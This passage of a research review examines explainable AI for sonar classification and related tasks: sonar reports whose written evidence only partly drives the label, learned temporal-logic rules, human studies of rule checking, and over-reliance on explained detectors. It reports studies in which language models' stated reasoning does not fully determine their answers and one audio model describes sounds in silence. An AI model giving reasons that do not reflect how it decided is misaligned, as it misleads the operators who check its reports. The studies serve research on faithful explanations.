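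Replacing the system's written evidence with the true values, however, barely changed accuracy, even in heavy noise, where its own machinery figures were off by 11.3 Hz on average and it misidentified about 14 percent of vessels. The true machinery frequencies are enough to identify the vessel type in this simulation, so if the label depended only on the written evidence, the true figures should have corrected most of those mistakes. They didn't, so something else must also influence the label.

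That something is the sound itself. When the language model writes the vessel type, its input still includes the encoder's features as well as the evidence it has just written. The formula that Zhang and colleagues used for training shows this:

L = −Σ log P(Aᵢ | S, A₍<ᵢ₎)

Aᵢ is the next piece of the report, A₍<ᵢ₎ is everything written so far, and S is the whole input, including the sound. Training minimizes L, which makes each correct piece of the report as probable as possible given the sound and the preceding text. The decision is therefore closer to D = h(E, F) than to the D = h(E) of the three-step chain. Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the test that the decision depends on both E and F.

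If the written machinery frequency is wrong, the sound may still lead to the right label. But even if the evidence is entirely correct, the label could be based partly on something the report never mentions.

Correcting the evidence is also less useful than it would be in a strict concept bottleneck. For example, an operator might see a machinery line at 190 Hz where the report gives 165 Hz, and correct the figure. In a strict bottleneck with the ranges in the table, this correction would move the label toward "passenger ship". In this classifier, the features from the original recording might keep the label at "cargo". The test with true evidence suggests that such corrections would seldom help.

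Zhang and colleagues measured how often the label was right after the model received false evidence, but not how often it changed to the type that the false figures described. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean either that the model followed the false evidence or that the contradictory input confused it. They also found that accuracy after false evidence was higher in heavy noise than in moderate noise, even though the sound should be a poorer guide there. They suggest that the model's reliance on the sound and on the evidence may vary with signal quality, but they did not test this.

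### When language models follow their own written reasons

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in text tasks where a simple calculation gives the answer from the intermediate steps. In one task, a language model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist and then adds up the points. If the researchers change a checklist item, only one total is correct, so they can see whether the model has followed the change.

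One of their 12 models was Qwen3 4B, which is from the same family and the same size as the sonar system's language model. In the chemistry task, its total agreed with its own checklist in 92 percent of cases, but agreed both before and after a change to the checklist in 68 percent. Across all the models, the average drop was about 18 to 23 percentage points in three of the four tasks. A conclusion that fits the evidence in a report therefore may not have come from that evidence.

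The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Similarly, in the sonar result, false evidence hurt much more than true evidence helped. This is a problem for operators, who edit a report to correct it.

Telling the models more firmly to use the checklist helped only a little. Training them to follow edited checklists helped substantially, and having an external program calculate the answer largely solved the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related method, Faithful CoT, which translates a question into a computer program and runs it. The paper says this does not work for open-ended reasoning, but choosing a vessel type from a few frequencies isn't open-ended.

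A short program could take over the sonar system's last step by comparing the reported figures with a table of ranges. The label would then depend only on those figures, so it would reflect every correction by an operator but also every error. In heavy noise, an average-sized error could turn the cargo ship's 165.0 Hz into 176.3 Hz, which is in the passenger ship's range. Zhang and colleagues report no trial with operators, so their results don't show whether operators would be better off with a less accurate label that they could fully check.

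The evidence a model states can also determine its label without having much to do with the sound. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this on everyday recordings of speech, music and other sounds. When they shortened two audio-language models' written reasoning or added mistakes to it, the answers often changed, so the reasoning did affect the answers. But when they replaced the sound with silence, one model, Audio Flamingo 3, often described sounds that weren't there. On one set of questions, a language model compared Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning about silence with its reasoning about the real recordings and rated their similarity at 3.65 out of 5 on average. The other model, Qwen2.5-Omni, more often answered that it could hear nothing.

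An account of a sonar contact is therefore faithful only if the evidence comes from the sound and the label comes from that evidence. Zhang and colleagues' system does well on the first condition in moderate noise, where its figures are close to the true ones, but only partly meets the second. An operator with a DEMON display can check the shaft and blade rates against the sound, but neither the display nor the report shows how much those rates contributed to the label.

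### Detecting ships in heavy noise

In a companion paper, *From Signals to Evidence, Part II*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to detection. The simulated sonar is a ring of 32 hydrophones, and each recording lasts two minutes. The ship's signal ranges from as powerful as the background noise to a thousand times weaker. The noise is real ocean noise below 250 Hz and artificial noise above it.

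The system detected all 1,440 targets and raised no false alarms in 288 recordings without a target. With only 288 such recordings, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a sonar that made a decision every two minutes, or 720 a day, would raise about seven false alarms daily, and if targets were rare, most of its alarms could be false.

The supporting evidence was much less accurate than the detections. About 67 percent of the frequency lines in the reports were real, and the reports included only 44 percent of the lines that were present. Estimates of the target's distance were off by 8.8 kilometers on average, compared with 6.8 kilometers for always answering 7.5 kilometers. The researchers had scaled every recording to the same loudness, which removed the most obvious clue to distance.

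The direction estimates look much better, with 1,420 of 1,440 exactly right. However, the simulated ships were always in one of 24 directions, 15 degrees apart, and the system had trained on the same 24. It may have learned only to choose among these, in which case it could do worse with a ship between two of them.

A sample report shows how hard it could be for an operator to tell good evidence from bad. It gives the correct direction, 60 degrees, with a support score of 0.99. It also gives a distance of 10 kilometers with a score of 0.81, but the ship was 25 kilometers away. These scores are the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words, and Li, Zhang and colleagues do not show that those probabilities are calibrated.

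The sample's explanation, which the researchers edited for illustration, links six of the ten highest-scoring lines to a possible source repeating 12.2 times a second. Each of the six is within 2 Hz of a multiple of 12.2. But the multiples are only 12.2 Hz apart, so a line at a random frequency has about a one in three chance of being that close to one. Ten random lines would produce six or more matches about 7 percent of the time, and more often if someone chose 12.2 after looking at the lines. The pattern may be real, but the six matches are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

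The sample report also opens with the decision that a target is present, above the direction and the frequency lines. If the language model writes the fields in that order, the written evidence can't influence the decision, contrary to the principle of stating evidence first. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the intervention test for detection, and they leave the relationship between the descriptions and the decisions to future work.

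### Real recordings

Both papers leave tests on real ships to future work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later work on recognition could use two public collections of ship recordings, ShipsEar and DeepShip. Other classifiers' results on these collections depend heavily on how researchers divide the recordings.

Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, trained a small network that was 99.1 percent accurate on the ShipsEar collection. They used a version made up of five-second clips, with no record of which clips came from the same recording. Clips from one recording could therefore be in both the training and test sets, and the network could have learned to recognize recordings instead of ship types.

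On DeepShip, Soti and colleagues could keep each recording entirely in one set. Their best test score fell to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false identifications and weights each vessel type equally. They also tried to reproduce another study's 95.1 percent result on DeepShip with a larger network. Their version reached 99.5 percent on the training recordings but only 62.1 percent on the others. The original publication omits some details, so they couldn't identify what caused the difference. Even 0.72 may be too favorable, because they split the data by recording, not by ship, and DeepShip has 609 recordings of only 265 vessels.

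A drop this large would not be surprising for Zhang and colleagues' system, because its simulated ships are much more orderly than real ones. Stated evidence might make such a failure easier to notice, since an operator could see that the reported shaft rate didn't match the display. The evidence might also transfer to real recordings better than the labels do, because a shaft rate is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on how the simulation defined a cargo ship.

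*Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* notes that the ShipsEar collection doesn't document shaft speeds, so researchers can't check reported speeds against true values. They can only compare one method of analysis with another. In one such comparison, on a recording of a work vessel, a new method agreed with DEMON on seven of ten peaks. A proper test of the evidence would need recordings of ships whose crews had logged the shaft speed, the number of blades and the machinery running at the time.

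## Learned rules, and whether people can read them

If a classifier's last step is to apply a written rule, its label depends only on the conditions in that rule. This was not true of Zhang and colleagues' sonar reports. Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria by hand, but a neural network can also learn a rule from examples, sometimes with almost no errors. It is much less clear that people can tell a good rule from a bad one by reading it. In an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, participants scored slightly worse than they would have by approving every rule without reading it.

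### "Always" and "eventually"

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time, such as a ship's position. Its basic element is a comparison, such as y > 20. Two operators then say when the comparison has to hold:

- □[a,b] means "always during": the comparison holds at every moment from a to b.
- ◇[a,b] means "eventually during": the comparison holds at one or more moments from a to b.

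Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, trained a network to separate normal ship tracks from abnormal ones. Normal vessels came in from the open sea and headed straight for a harbor. Abnormal ones veered toward an island, or approached it and then went back out to sea. The network learned this rule for a normal vessel:

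□[9,14](y > 23.37) ∧ ◇[60,60](x < 27.96)

Here x and y are the vessel's coordinates and ∧ means "and". In English, y must stay above 23.37 from second 9 to second 14, and x must be below 27.96 at second 60. "Eventually" makes no difference in the condition on x, because its window is a single moment.

Li and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that normal vessels keep away from the island between seconds 9 and 14 and end up at the harbor. A reader would need a map to see this, since neither place appears in the formula. The explanation also includes more than the formula requires. A vessel that visited the island at second 20 could still count as normal, and the condition on x covers everything on one side of a line, not just the harbor.

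The same formula gives a score called robustness, which measures how far a track is from breaking the rule. For a single comparison, robustness is the distance between the measurement and the threshold. "Always" takes the smallest distance in its window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two results. Suppose a vessel's lowest y between seconds 9 and 14 is 24.00, and its x at second 60 is 20.00. The two distances are 24.00 − 23.37 = 0.63 and 27.96 − 20.00 = 7.96, so the vessel passes narrowly, with a robustness of 0.63. An operator could see that the condition on y is the one to check, which an ordinary confidence score would not show.

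### How a network becomes a formula

Li and colleagues' network has four layers. The first compares the measurements with thresholds, the second applies "always" and "eventually" over time windows, and the last two join the results with "and" and "or". Training sets the thresholds, the windows and a grid of switches that determines which parts the rule includes. A program then deletes every part it can remove without changing the error rate.

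Taking the smallest or largest value makes training difficult because only one moment in the window then affects the result. Networks of this kind often use a smooth approximation instead, but the network's answer can then differ from that of its own rule. Li and colleagues give the example of a signal with the values 1.1, 1, 0 and −1, which must eventually exceed 1. The signal satisfies this rule by 0.1, but the usual approximation gives −0.202, so the network would reject it. Their own approximation gives 0.073, and they prove that, with suitable settings, it always has the correct sign. The written rule is then faithful, meaning that it always gives the same answer as the network.

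A faithful rule can still be one of many that fit the data. The table translates the rules that four methods learned for the same ship tracks.

| Method | Rule for a normal vessel | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' network | y > 23.37 throughout 9–14, and x < 27.96 at 60 | 0% |
| Similar network with the usual approximation | y > 23.72 throughout 0–15, and x < 20.23 at 60 | 0.75% |
| Boosted decision trees | x ≤ 30.85 at some time in 28–53, and both y > 21.31 and x > 11.10 throughout 2–26 | 1.00% |
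| Online learning | From some starting time in 0–38, y > 19.88 throughout the period 21–27 seconds later, and x < 34.08 throughout the period 11–36 seconds later | 8.85% |

The online learning rule is hard to follow even in English, because it has one time window inside another. The other three rules are easier to read and nearly equal in accuracy, but they can classify the same new vessel differently. If y stayed above 24 and x was 25 at second 60, Li and colleagues' rule would classify the vessel as normal, and the similar network's rule would classify it as abnormal. An operator who saw only one of these rules might mistake its thresholds for facts about suspicious behavior, when they are only one way of separating the examples.

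Researchers have also used temporal logic for radio networks. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes rules, learned from records of wireless performance, that network operators can "validate, understand, and act upon". *Guided by Stars* (2025) limits each of its formulas to five elements and, in the final experiments, one variable. It limits the variables on the grounds that formulas with many of them are hard to interpret and check by eye.

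### Rule lists for radar gestures

*Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks* (Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues, 2025) compared learned rules for hand gestures with handmade rules and an ordinary deep network. The researchers used recordings of people swiping in four directions or pushing toward a small radar. For each gesture, they calculated the hand's average distance, speed, horizontal angle and vertical angle, and the strength of the echo.

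Their network, RL-Net, learns an ordered list of if-then rules. It first turns the measurements into yes-or-no inputs, each 1 or 0. In each rule, an input has a weight of 1 if it must be true, −1 if it must be false, and 0 if it doesn't matter. The network then calculates

y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and the rule fits only if y = 1. For the rule "x₁ is true and x₂ is false", the formula reduces to y = x₁ − x₂, which equals 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. RL-Net goes down the list, uses the first rule that fits, and falls back on a default if none does.

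Seifi and colleagues trained RL-Net on six people and tested it on six others, before and after adjusting it to each new person. They compared it with MIRA, which uses rules throughout, and XentricAI, a neural network with post-hoc explanations. The scores below mix accuracy and F1, a measure that combines missed and false identifications.

| System | Before adjustment to the user | After adjustment |
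|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 79.7% | 94.9% |
| RL-Net | about 90% | 93.0% |
| XentricAI | 95% | 90.2% |

The black-box model was most accurate on people who weren't in its training data, while the handmade rules were most accurate after adjustment. Readable rules therefore don't have to be less accurate, although MIRA needed manual tuning to reach that accuracy. The comparison is rough because XentricAI also had to detect when a gesture was taking place.

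RL-Net's original design produced about 240 conditions in total and scored 84 percent. Changes to the training cut the total to about 56 and raised the score to 90 percent. After adjustment, each person's list had five rules with a total of 11 to 36 conditions. The longest list has about seven conditions per rule, and to understand why the fourth rule applied, a reader also has to work out why the first three didn't. Seifi and colleagues leave testing with users to future work.

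### Deriving a tree from a finished network

Retraining isn't always an option, so some researchers try to extract rules from an existing network. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), of the arms manufacturer KNDS and the Bundeswehr university in Munich, describe a method in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*.

One method builds a decision tree from a network. It runs an input through the network and records how strongly each neuron responds. Working backward from the answer, it keeps only the connections that carry a large enough value to matter to the next neuron. The remaining neurons become steps in a decision path, each labeled with the inputs that contributed to it. In a deeper network, a step can contain a smaller path for the layer before it. The method repeats this for many inputs and merges the paths into a tree.

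In their example, a tree classifies landscapes by temperature, altitude and humidity. A path might combine "warm", "flat" and "wet" and end at one of seven landscapes, such as jungle or swamp. These inputs already have names, but if the same method started from a sonar spectrogram, the tree would branch on the brightness of individual pixels, and an operator would gain little from reading it.

The result also depends on how large a value must be for the method to keep it. Suppose a neuron responds when its inputs add up to more than 1, and it receives 0.8 from one connection and 0.1 from each of three others. The total is 1.1, so it responds. If the method drops contributions below 0.2, the path shows only the 0.8, which wouldn't have been enough to make the neuron respond. Seidel and Borghoff built a working prototype and expect such trees to increase trust, but report no test with people.

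*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) extracts a rule from an image classifier by turning one of its decisions into a scorecard. To pass as a school bus, an image needs five points, which it might earn for rows of windows, yellow panels and wheels. One bus earned 14, while an ambulance earned two, for its wheels. Across 20 randomly chosen categories, the scorecards matched the classifier's decisions 98.4 percent of the time, counting acceptances and rejections equally.

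But most of the images to reject were easy. When Tredowicz and colleagues used only the five categories most similar to the target, according to the network, agreement was 85 percent for school buses and 67 percent for beagles. An operator would most need an explanation in cases like these, where one kind of target closely resembles another. Tredowicz and colleagues also say their results do not show that people can learn the rule unaided.

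### Few researchers check with people

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identified 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed rules in temporal logic were interpretable. Three cited social science research to support their approach, but none of the 25 built such research into its method or tested the claim on people.

Siu later took part in a much wider search, reported in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7 percent, tested their explanations with people. This figure is probably too low, because the search relied on words in titles and abstracts and would have missed tests described only in the body of a paper. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five included a test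 with users, which would still leave most claims of explainability untested.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and some came from research groups that work on formal methods, which use mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Thirteen rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

The participants judged rules for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a temporal-logic rule, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rule would win. They had three possible answers:

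- The rule is valid, because every plan that follows it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can follow it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plans that follow it lose.

Suppose the rule says that the blue robot must always stay two squares away from red robots and must eventually reach the flag. A robot that reaches the flag and stays there follows the rule but doesn't win, so the rule is invalid. Someone who first thinks of a robot that follows the rule and wins by taking the flag home may never look for this case.

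After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned more money for more correct answers. On average, they answered 45 percent correctly. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33 percent, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent, because half the rules were valid.

Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, and suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. When someone is checking a system, wrongly approving a rule is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits failure.

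Each rule appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, though they tended to prefer the English. The length and complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, but all of them were short. Siu told MIT News (2023), in *Method to interpret AI might not be so interpretable after all*, that the rules were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

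People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better than the others. They were also very confident, but their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a commander who asked how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about whether to accept an answer. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

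### Why plain English may not be enough

Earlier studies suggest that people understand the symbols in a formula more easily than its implications. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer with students taking a course on the formal language Z. The students were right 89 percent of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79 percent about logical implications, and 63 percent about operations that were only partly specified. Translating a formula into English helps readers with the symbols, but they still have to work out the consequences.

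Familiar words can even make rules harder to read correctly. In studies by Vinter and colleagues, computer scientists trained in the formal notation Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a rule referred to things in the real world. This is a problem for symbolic explanations, which are appealing because their terms refer to real things. An operator who reads "stays away from the island" may assume that the rule covers the whole voyage, when it covers only six seconds.

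Siu and colleagues do not treat their 45 percent as an estimate of how people would perform in real operations. The rules in their study restricted a robot's plans instead of classifying signals, few participants were experts, and none took part as a military operator. Participants were also new to the task and had little to lose by approving a bad rule.

The capture-the-flag task was also harder than checking one label. It was like asking whether every possible contact that fits a rule would be a warship, whereas a sonar operator needs to know only whether this contact fits. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants all had some experience of temporal logic and judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, although they had only two possible answers. The capture-the-flag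 result matters more to people who approve rules before use than to operators. A reviewer of Patriot's written criteria, for example, would have had to think of friendly aircraft that also met them.

### Whether practice and feedback help

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also at Lincoln Laboratory, tried to improve performance. They tested 55 adults on a similar game in which the answer was either valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The rules used English words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

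One group only judged the rules. The others had to draw routes for the robot before answering. They needed three routes that followed the rule and won to call it valid, but only one that followed it and lost to call it invalid. In one of these groups, the software also checked whether each route followed the rule. The table leaves out people who gave up.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
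|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes and received feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of 10 percentage points, and one session may be too short for practice to help. Even so, a reviewer who is wrong about a third of the rules would be unacceptable in most real uses.

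The approval bias was less clear this time, since participants were not significantly worse on invalid rules. But the drawings show how it could arise. When a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that followed the rule. It is easy to mistake three winning routes for proof that a rule guarantees a win, but they show only that a win is possible, whereas one losing route that followed the rule would prove the rule invalid.

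One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Software could help people do the same. Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to find routes that only just satisfy a rule and showing these to the reviewer. For the ship-tracking rule, software could display the strangest tracks that still count as normal, such as one that visits the island at second 20. An operator could then spot the problem on a map without finding it in the formula.

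Some evidence suggests that people cope better when they can explore a system's behavior. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that participants with no training in logic could use an interactive tool to ask about an AI agent's behavior in a form of temporal logic and understand the results. Some had trouble with parts of the tool, but many said it became easier after they had explored it. These findings don't contradict the Lincoln Laboratory results, because asking to see a particular behavior is less demanding than ruling out every bad one.

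Being able to state a rule is also different from being able to use it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants who saw fully correct explanations predicted an AI's output at least 80 percent of the time, but only 12 of them could describe its rule, which concerned local peaks or troughs. In a group shown explanations that were 85 percent correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but nine of them predicted less than 80 percent of the outputs. Asking operators to explain a classifier's rule would therefore be a poor test of whether they can predict its outputs.

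### Leaving out irrelevant detail

Another approach is to shorten the explanation. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of doing this. Removal deletes a condition that every case under consideration meets, and clustering merges details that lead to the same result.

One of their examples is a rule that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, removal deletes that condition. If growing in water and growing in mud both show that a flower needs water, clustering replaces them with "water or mud".

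In the experiment, 99 people learned to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations, then judged six new cases without any. Some participants saw full explanations, while others saw versions shortened by removal, clustering or both.

Clustering made people more accurate, with or without removal. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People whose explanations used both methods answered faster than those who saw full explanations or clustering alone, so Saribatur and colleagues credit removal with reducing mental effort. The evidence is stronger for speed than for accuracy, where the overall effect was barely significant.

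The shorter explanations did not significantly change people's confidence. Participants were more confident on average when they were right (80 out of 100) than when they were wrong (69), unlike the formal-methods experts in the capture-the-flag study. They were also better at recognizing cases that belonged to a category (82 percent correct) than cases that didn't (70 percent), and shortening the explanations did not change this gap.

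These results favor giving an operator a few grouped reasons over a full list of conditions, particularly when time is short. But a condition that is irrelevant to the cases the designers considered may matter in others. If someone later finds a flower without spiky leaves, the full rule will correctly classify it as unscented, while the shortened rule may classify it as scented. Similarly, a sonar rule for merchant ships might omit a speed limit because every vessel in the training data was slow, and then classify a torpedo that met the remaining conditions as a merchant ship. An operator who had seen only the shortened rule would not know that it omitted the speed limit.

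## Specialists working with an explained detector

Explanations tend to make people follow a machine's advice more closely, but it is much less certain that they help people notice its mistakes. Very few researchers have tested this with military crews, though one group of mine hunters did try heat maps. The closest other evidence comes from sleep medicine, drone security and dermatology, and from larger experiments on members of the public.

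### Marking arousals in sleep recordings

A sleep scorer's job is a lot like a sonar operator's. Scorers scroll through hours of recordings of brain waves, breathing, pulse and leg movements, looking for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professional scorers score recordings with and without a neural network that marks likely arousals. All eight had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten. The two jobs differ in that arousals are common, at more than 20 an hour in these recordings, whereas a sonar operator may wait weeks for a submarine.

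Each scorer reviewed about three hours of sleep recordings from each of four patients. For two patients, they scored the recording unaided and then checked it against the detector's marks. For the other two, they saw the marks from the start. In each pair, one session used a black-box version that showed only the marked regions, and the other used an explained version.

The explained version plotted the detector's confidence over time, with the threshold for marking an arousal. For each mark, it displayed the ten most influential channels, with the most important points colored. Because this combined a heat map with a score, the experiment can't separate their effects. Scorers rated the two about equally helpful, at 8.4 out of 10 for the colored channels and 8.5 for the confidence plot.

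Whether the detector improved accuracy depends on which standard defines an arousal, and Kraft and colleagues used two. The first was the hospital's own marks, which a single expert had made for each recording during routine work. The detector had been trained on the same hospital's marks for other patients. The second was a consensus of the hospital's marks and the eight scorers' unaided marks, computed with a statistical method that gave more weight to the more reliable scorers.

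They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

| Who marked the arousals | F1 against the hospital's marks | F1 against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after checking the detector's marks | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Detector alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The detector helped a great deal by the hospital's standard but not at all by the consensus. The next table helps explain why. It shows the number of marks, averaged over the eight scorers, for the two recordings they first scored alone.

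| | Before seeing the detector's marks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arousals marked | 107 | 154 |
| Marks that match the hospital's | 58 | 88 |
| Marks that match the consensus | 51 | 64 |

Of the roughly 47 marks each scorer added, 30 were improvements when judged against the hospital's marks, but only 13 were when judged against the consensus. The hospital's expert had marked 160 arousals in these recordings, while the consensus accepted only 76. The detector had learned to mark arousals as freely as the hospital did, and its developers had also tuned it to avoid misses. It then led the scorers to mark more freely too.

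Neither standard is neutral. The consensus comes entirely from human marks, so it can't include an arousal that only the detector found. The scorers also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. A sonar trial could avoid this problem by using contacts whose identity is known from other records.

### What explanation and timing changed

Kraft and colleagues report that when scorers used the detector as a later check, they performed about 30 percent better with the explained version than with the black box. Performance here means the scorers' F1 with assistance divided by the detector's own F1 on the same recording, with the hospital's marks as the standard.

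| Session | Detector's F1 | Scorers' F1 with assistance | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box from the start | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |
| Explained from the start | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| Black box as a later check | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| Explained as a later check | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |

The ratio of the scorers' F1 to the detector's F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.90, an increase of 30 percent. The scorers' F1 rose only about 13 percent, from 0.52 to 0.59. The ratio also rose because the detector did worse on the recording with explanations. When scorers had assistance from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with explanations than without. A higher ratio shows that scorers came closer to the detector's score, which is an improvement only if the detector is a good model to follow.

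Each type of session also used the same patient for every scorer, so the patient whose recording came with explanations as a later check may simply have been easier for people to score. Rotating the patients among the four types of session would have removed this doubt.

Explanations roughly doubled the time scorers took, partly because the experiment required them to engage with the explanations. They sped up once they had seen a few. Sessions with a later check also took about twice as long as those with assistance from the start, because scorers went over the recording twice.

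Checking with the detector later did seem to produce better totals. Doctors rely on the number of arousals per hour, and scorers generally marked fewer arousals than the hospital had. This undercount was about 24 percentage points smaller when they worked alone before using the detector. Even so, six of the eight scorers preferred to have the detector from the start. One warned that having it from the start could be "somewhat tempting for newcomers".

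### Trusting the detector more than oneself

At the end, the scorers rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4 out of 10 on average. They rated their trust in the detector lower, at 7.3, when it was a black box, and slightly higher, at 8.8, when it came with explanations.

All eight had a lower F1 than the detector when working alone and judged by the hospital's standard, so trusting it more was justified for each of them. It was justified for only three when the consensus was the standard. That comparison somewhat understates the detector's performance, since a higher threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.51 to 0.59, but four of the eight would still have scored higher.

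The scorers' extra trust in the explained version is harder to justify by either standard. Both versions used the same network, so explaining a mark did not make it more likely to be correct. By the hospital's standard, the detector was less accurate on the recordings with explanations, with an F1 of about 0.65 compared with 0.75 on the others.

The explanations also gave the scorers a reason for caution, because they showed that breathing and pulse were the most influential signals overall, although professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. Breathing and pulse may still be useful evidence, since both often change during an arousal. One scorer noticed that the detector relied on very different data from what human scorers normally watch, and another suggested giving brain waves priority. Still, the scorers rated the plausibility of the explanations 8.5 out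 of 10 on average.

One scorer trusted the detector far too much and said it had marked 95 percent of arousals correctly. On the two recordings that the scorers first marked alone, only 62 percent of the detector's marks matched the hospital's and 35 percent matched the consensus. By the consensus standard, this scorer had 156 false alarms before checking the detector's marks and 236 after.

In the session where the black-box detector was available from the start, the same person looked only at the places it had marked, accepted nearly all of them, and finished in five minutes. By the hospital's standard, this gave the most accurate total of any scorer in that session. The total was accurate because the detector happened to do well on that recording. If it had done worse, the same approach would have carried its mistakes into the report. An operator's good results over a few days can therefore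 hide over-reliance on the detector.

### Warranted and blind reliance

To tell whether people follow a machine for good reason, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without it. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, recorded people's decisions before and after they used an explanation. The system they tested looks for cyberattacks on drones by combining network traffic with flight data.

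The study's 57 participants had experience with AI but did not have to be drone operators. Each reviewed 20 alerts, 14 of them right and six wrong. One group saw only the system's verdict. A second also had a dashboard showing which features had influenced the verdict, what would have changed it, and what happened when they altered a value. A third could ask a language model about the same evidence and get answers in ordinary prose.

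Nguyen and colleagues used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed for separating warranted from blind reliance:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong first answers that they change to the machine's right answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of a person's right first answers that they keep when the machine is wrong.

Someone who always copies the machine scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. Someone who relied on it ideally would score 1 on both.

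| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but copying the system would have been right 70 percent of the time. The dashboard group beat that by four points and the conversation group by one. Most of the gain over the first group could have come from agreeing with the system more often, without getting better at recognizing when it was wrong.

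Self-reliance fell sharply. When the system disagreed with them, people who could talk to the language model gave up an average of 89 percent of their right answers, but corrected only 48 percent of their wrong answers when the system was right. These averages are rough because each person saw only six wrong alerts and would have misjudged some of them at first. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences among the three groups as a whole, so the gap between the dashboard and conversation groups is less certain than the drop relative to the group with no explanation.

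Participants' ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. Average trust was 4.23 for the conversation and 4.20 for the dashboard, and participants rated the conversation slightly higher for usefulness and understanding. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent narrative makes uncertainty less noticeable and advice easier to accept. This is relevant to sonar systems that write reports in prose, such as Zhang and colleagues', although those reports also give figures operators can check on a display.

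The experiment was harder than most real work in one respect, because the researchers chose alerts for which the system's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. With a calibrated score, participants might have kept more of their right answers. But they were reviewing incidents afterward and did not have to decide while a drone was in the air.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making people stop and check a system's output before they can accept it, for example by matching it to a particular trend in the data. In sonar, an operator might have to click on the propeller line shown as evidence for the classifier's label before accepting that label. They have not yet tested such a design.

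### Correcting the machine's concepts

Named concepts might protect people better, because people can compare each concept with what they see. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottlenecks with 12 doctors and trainees who had dermatology expertise, and with 104 other people who played blackjack.

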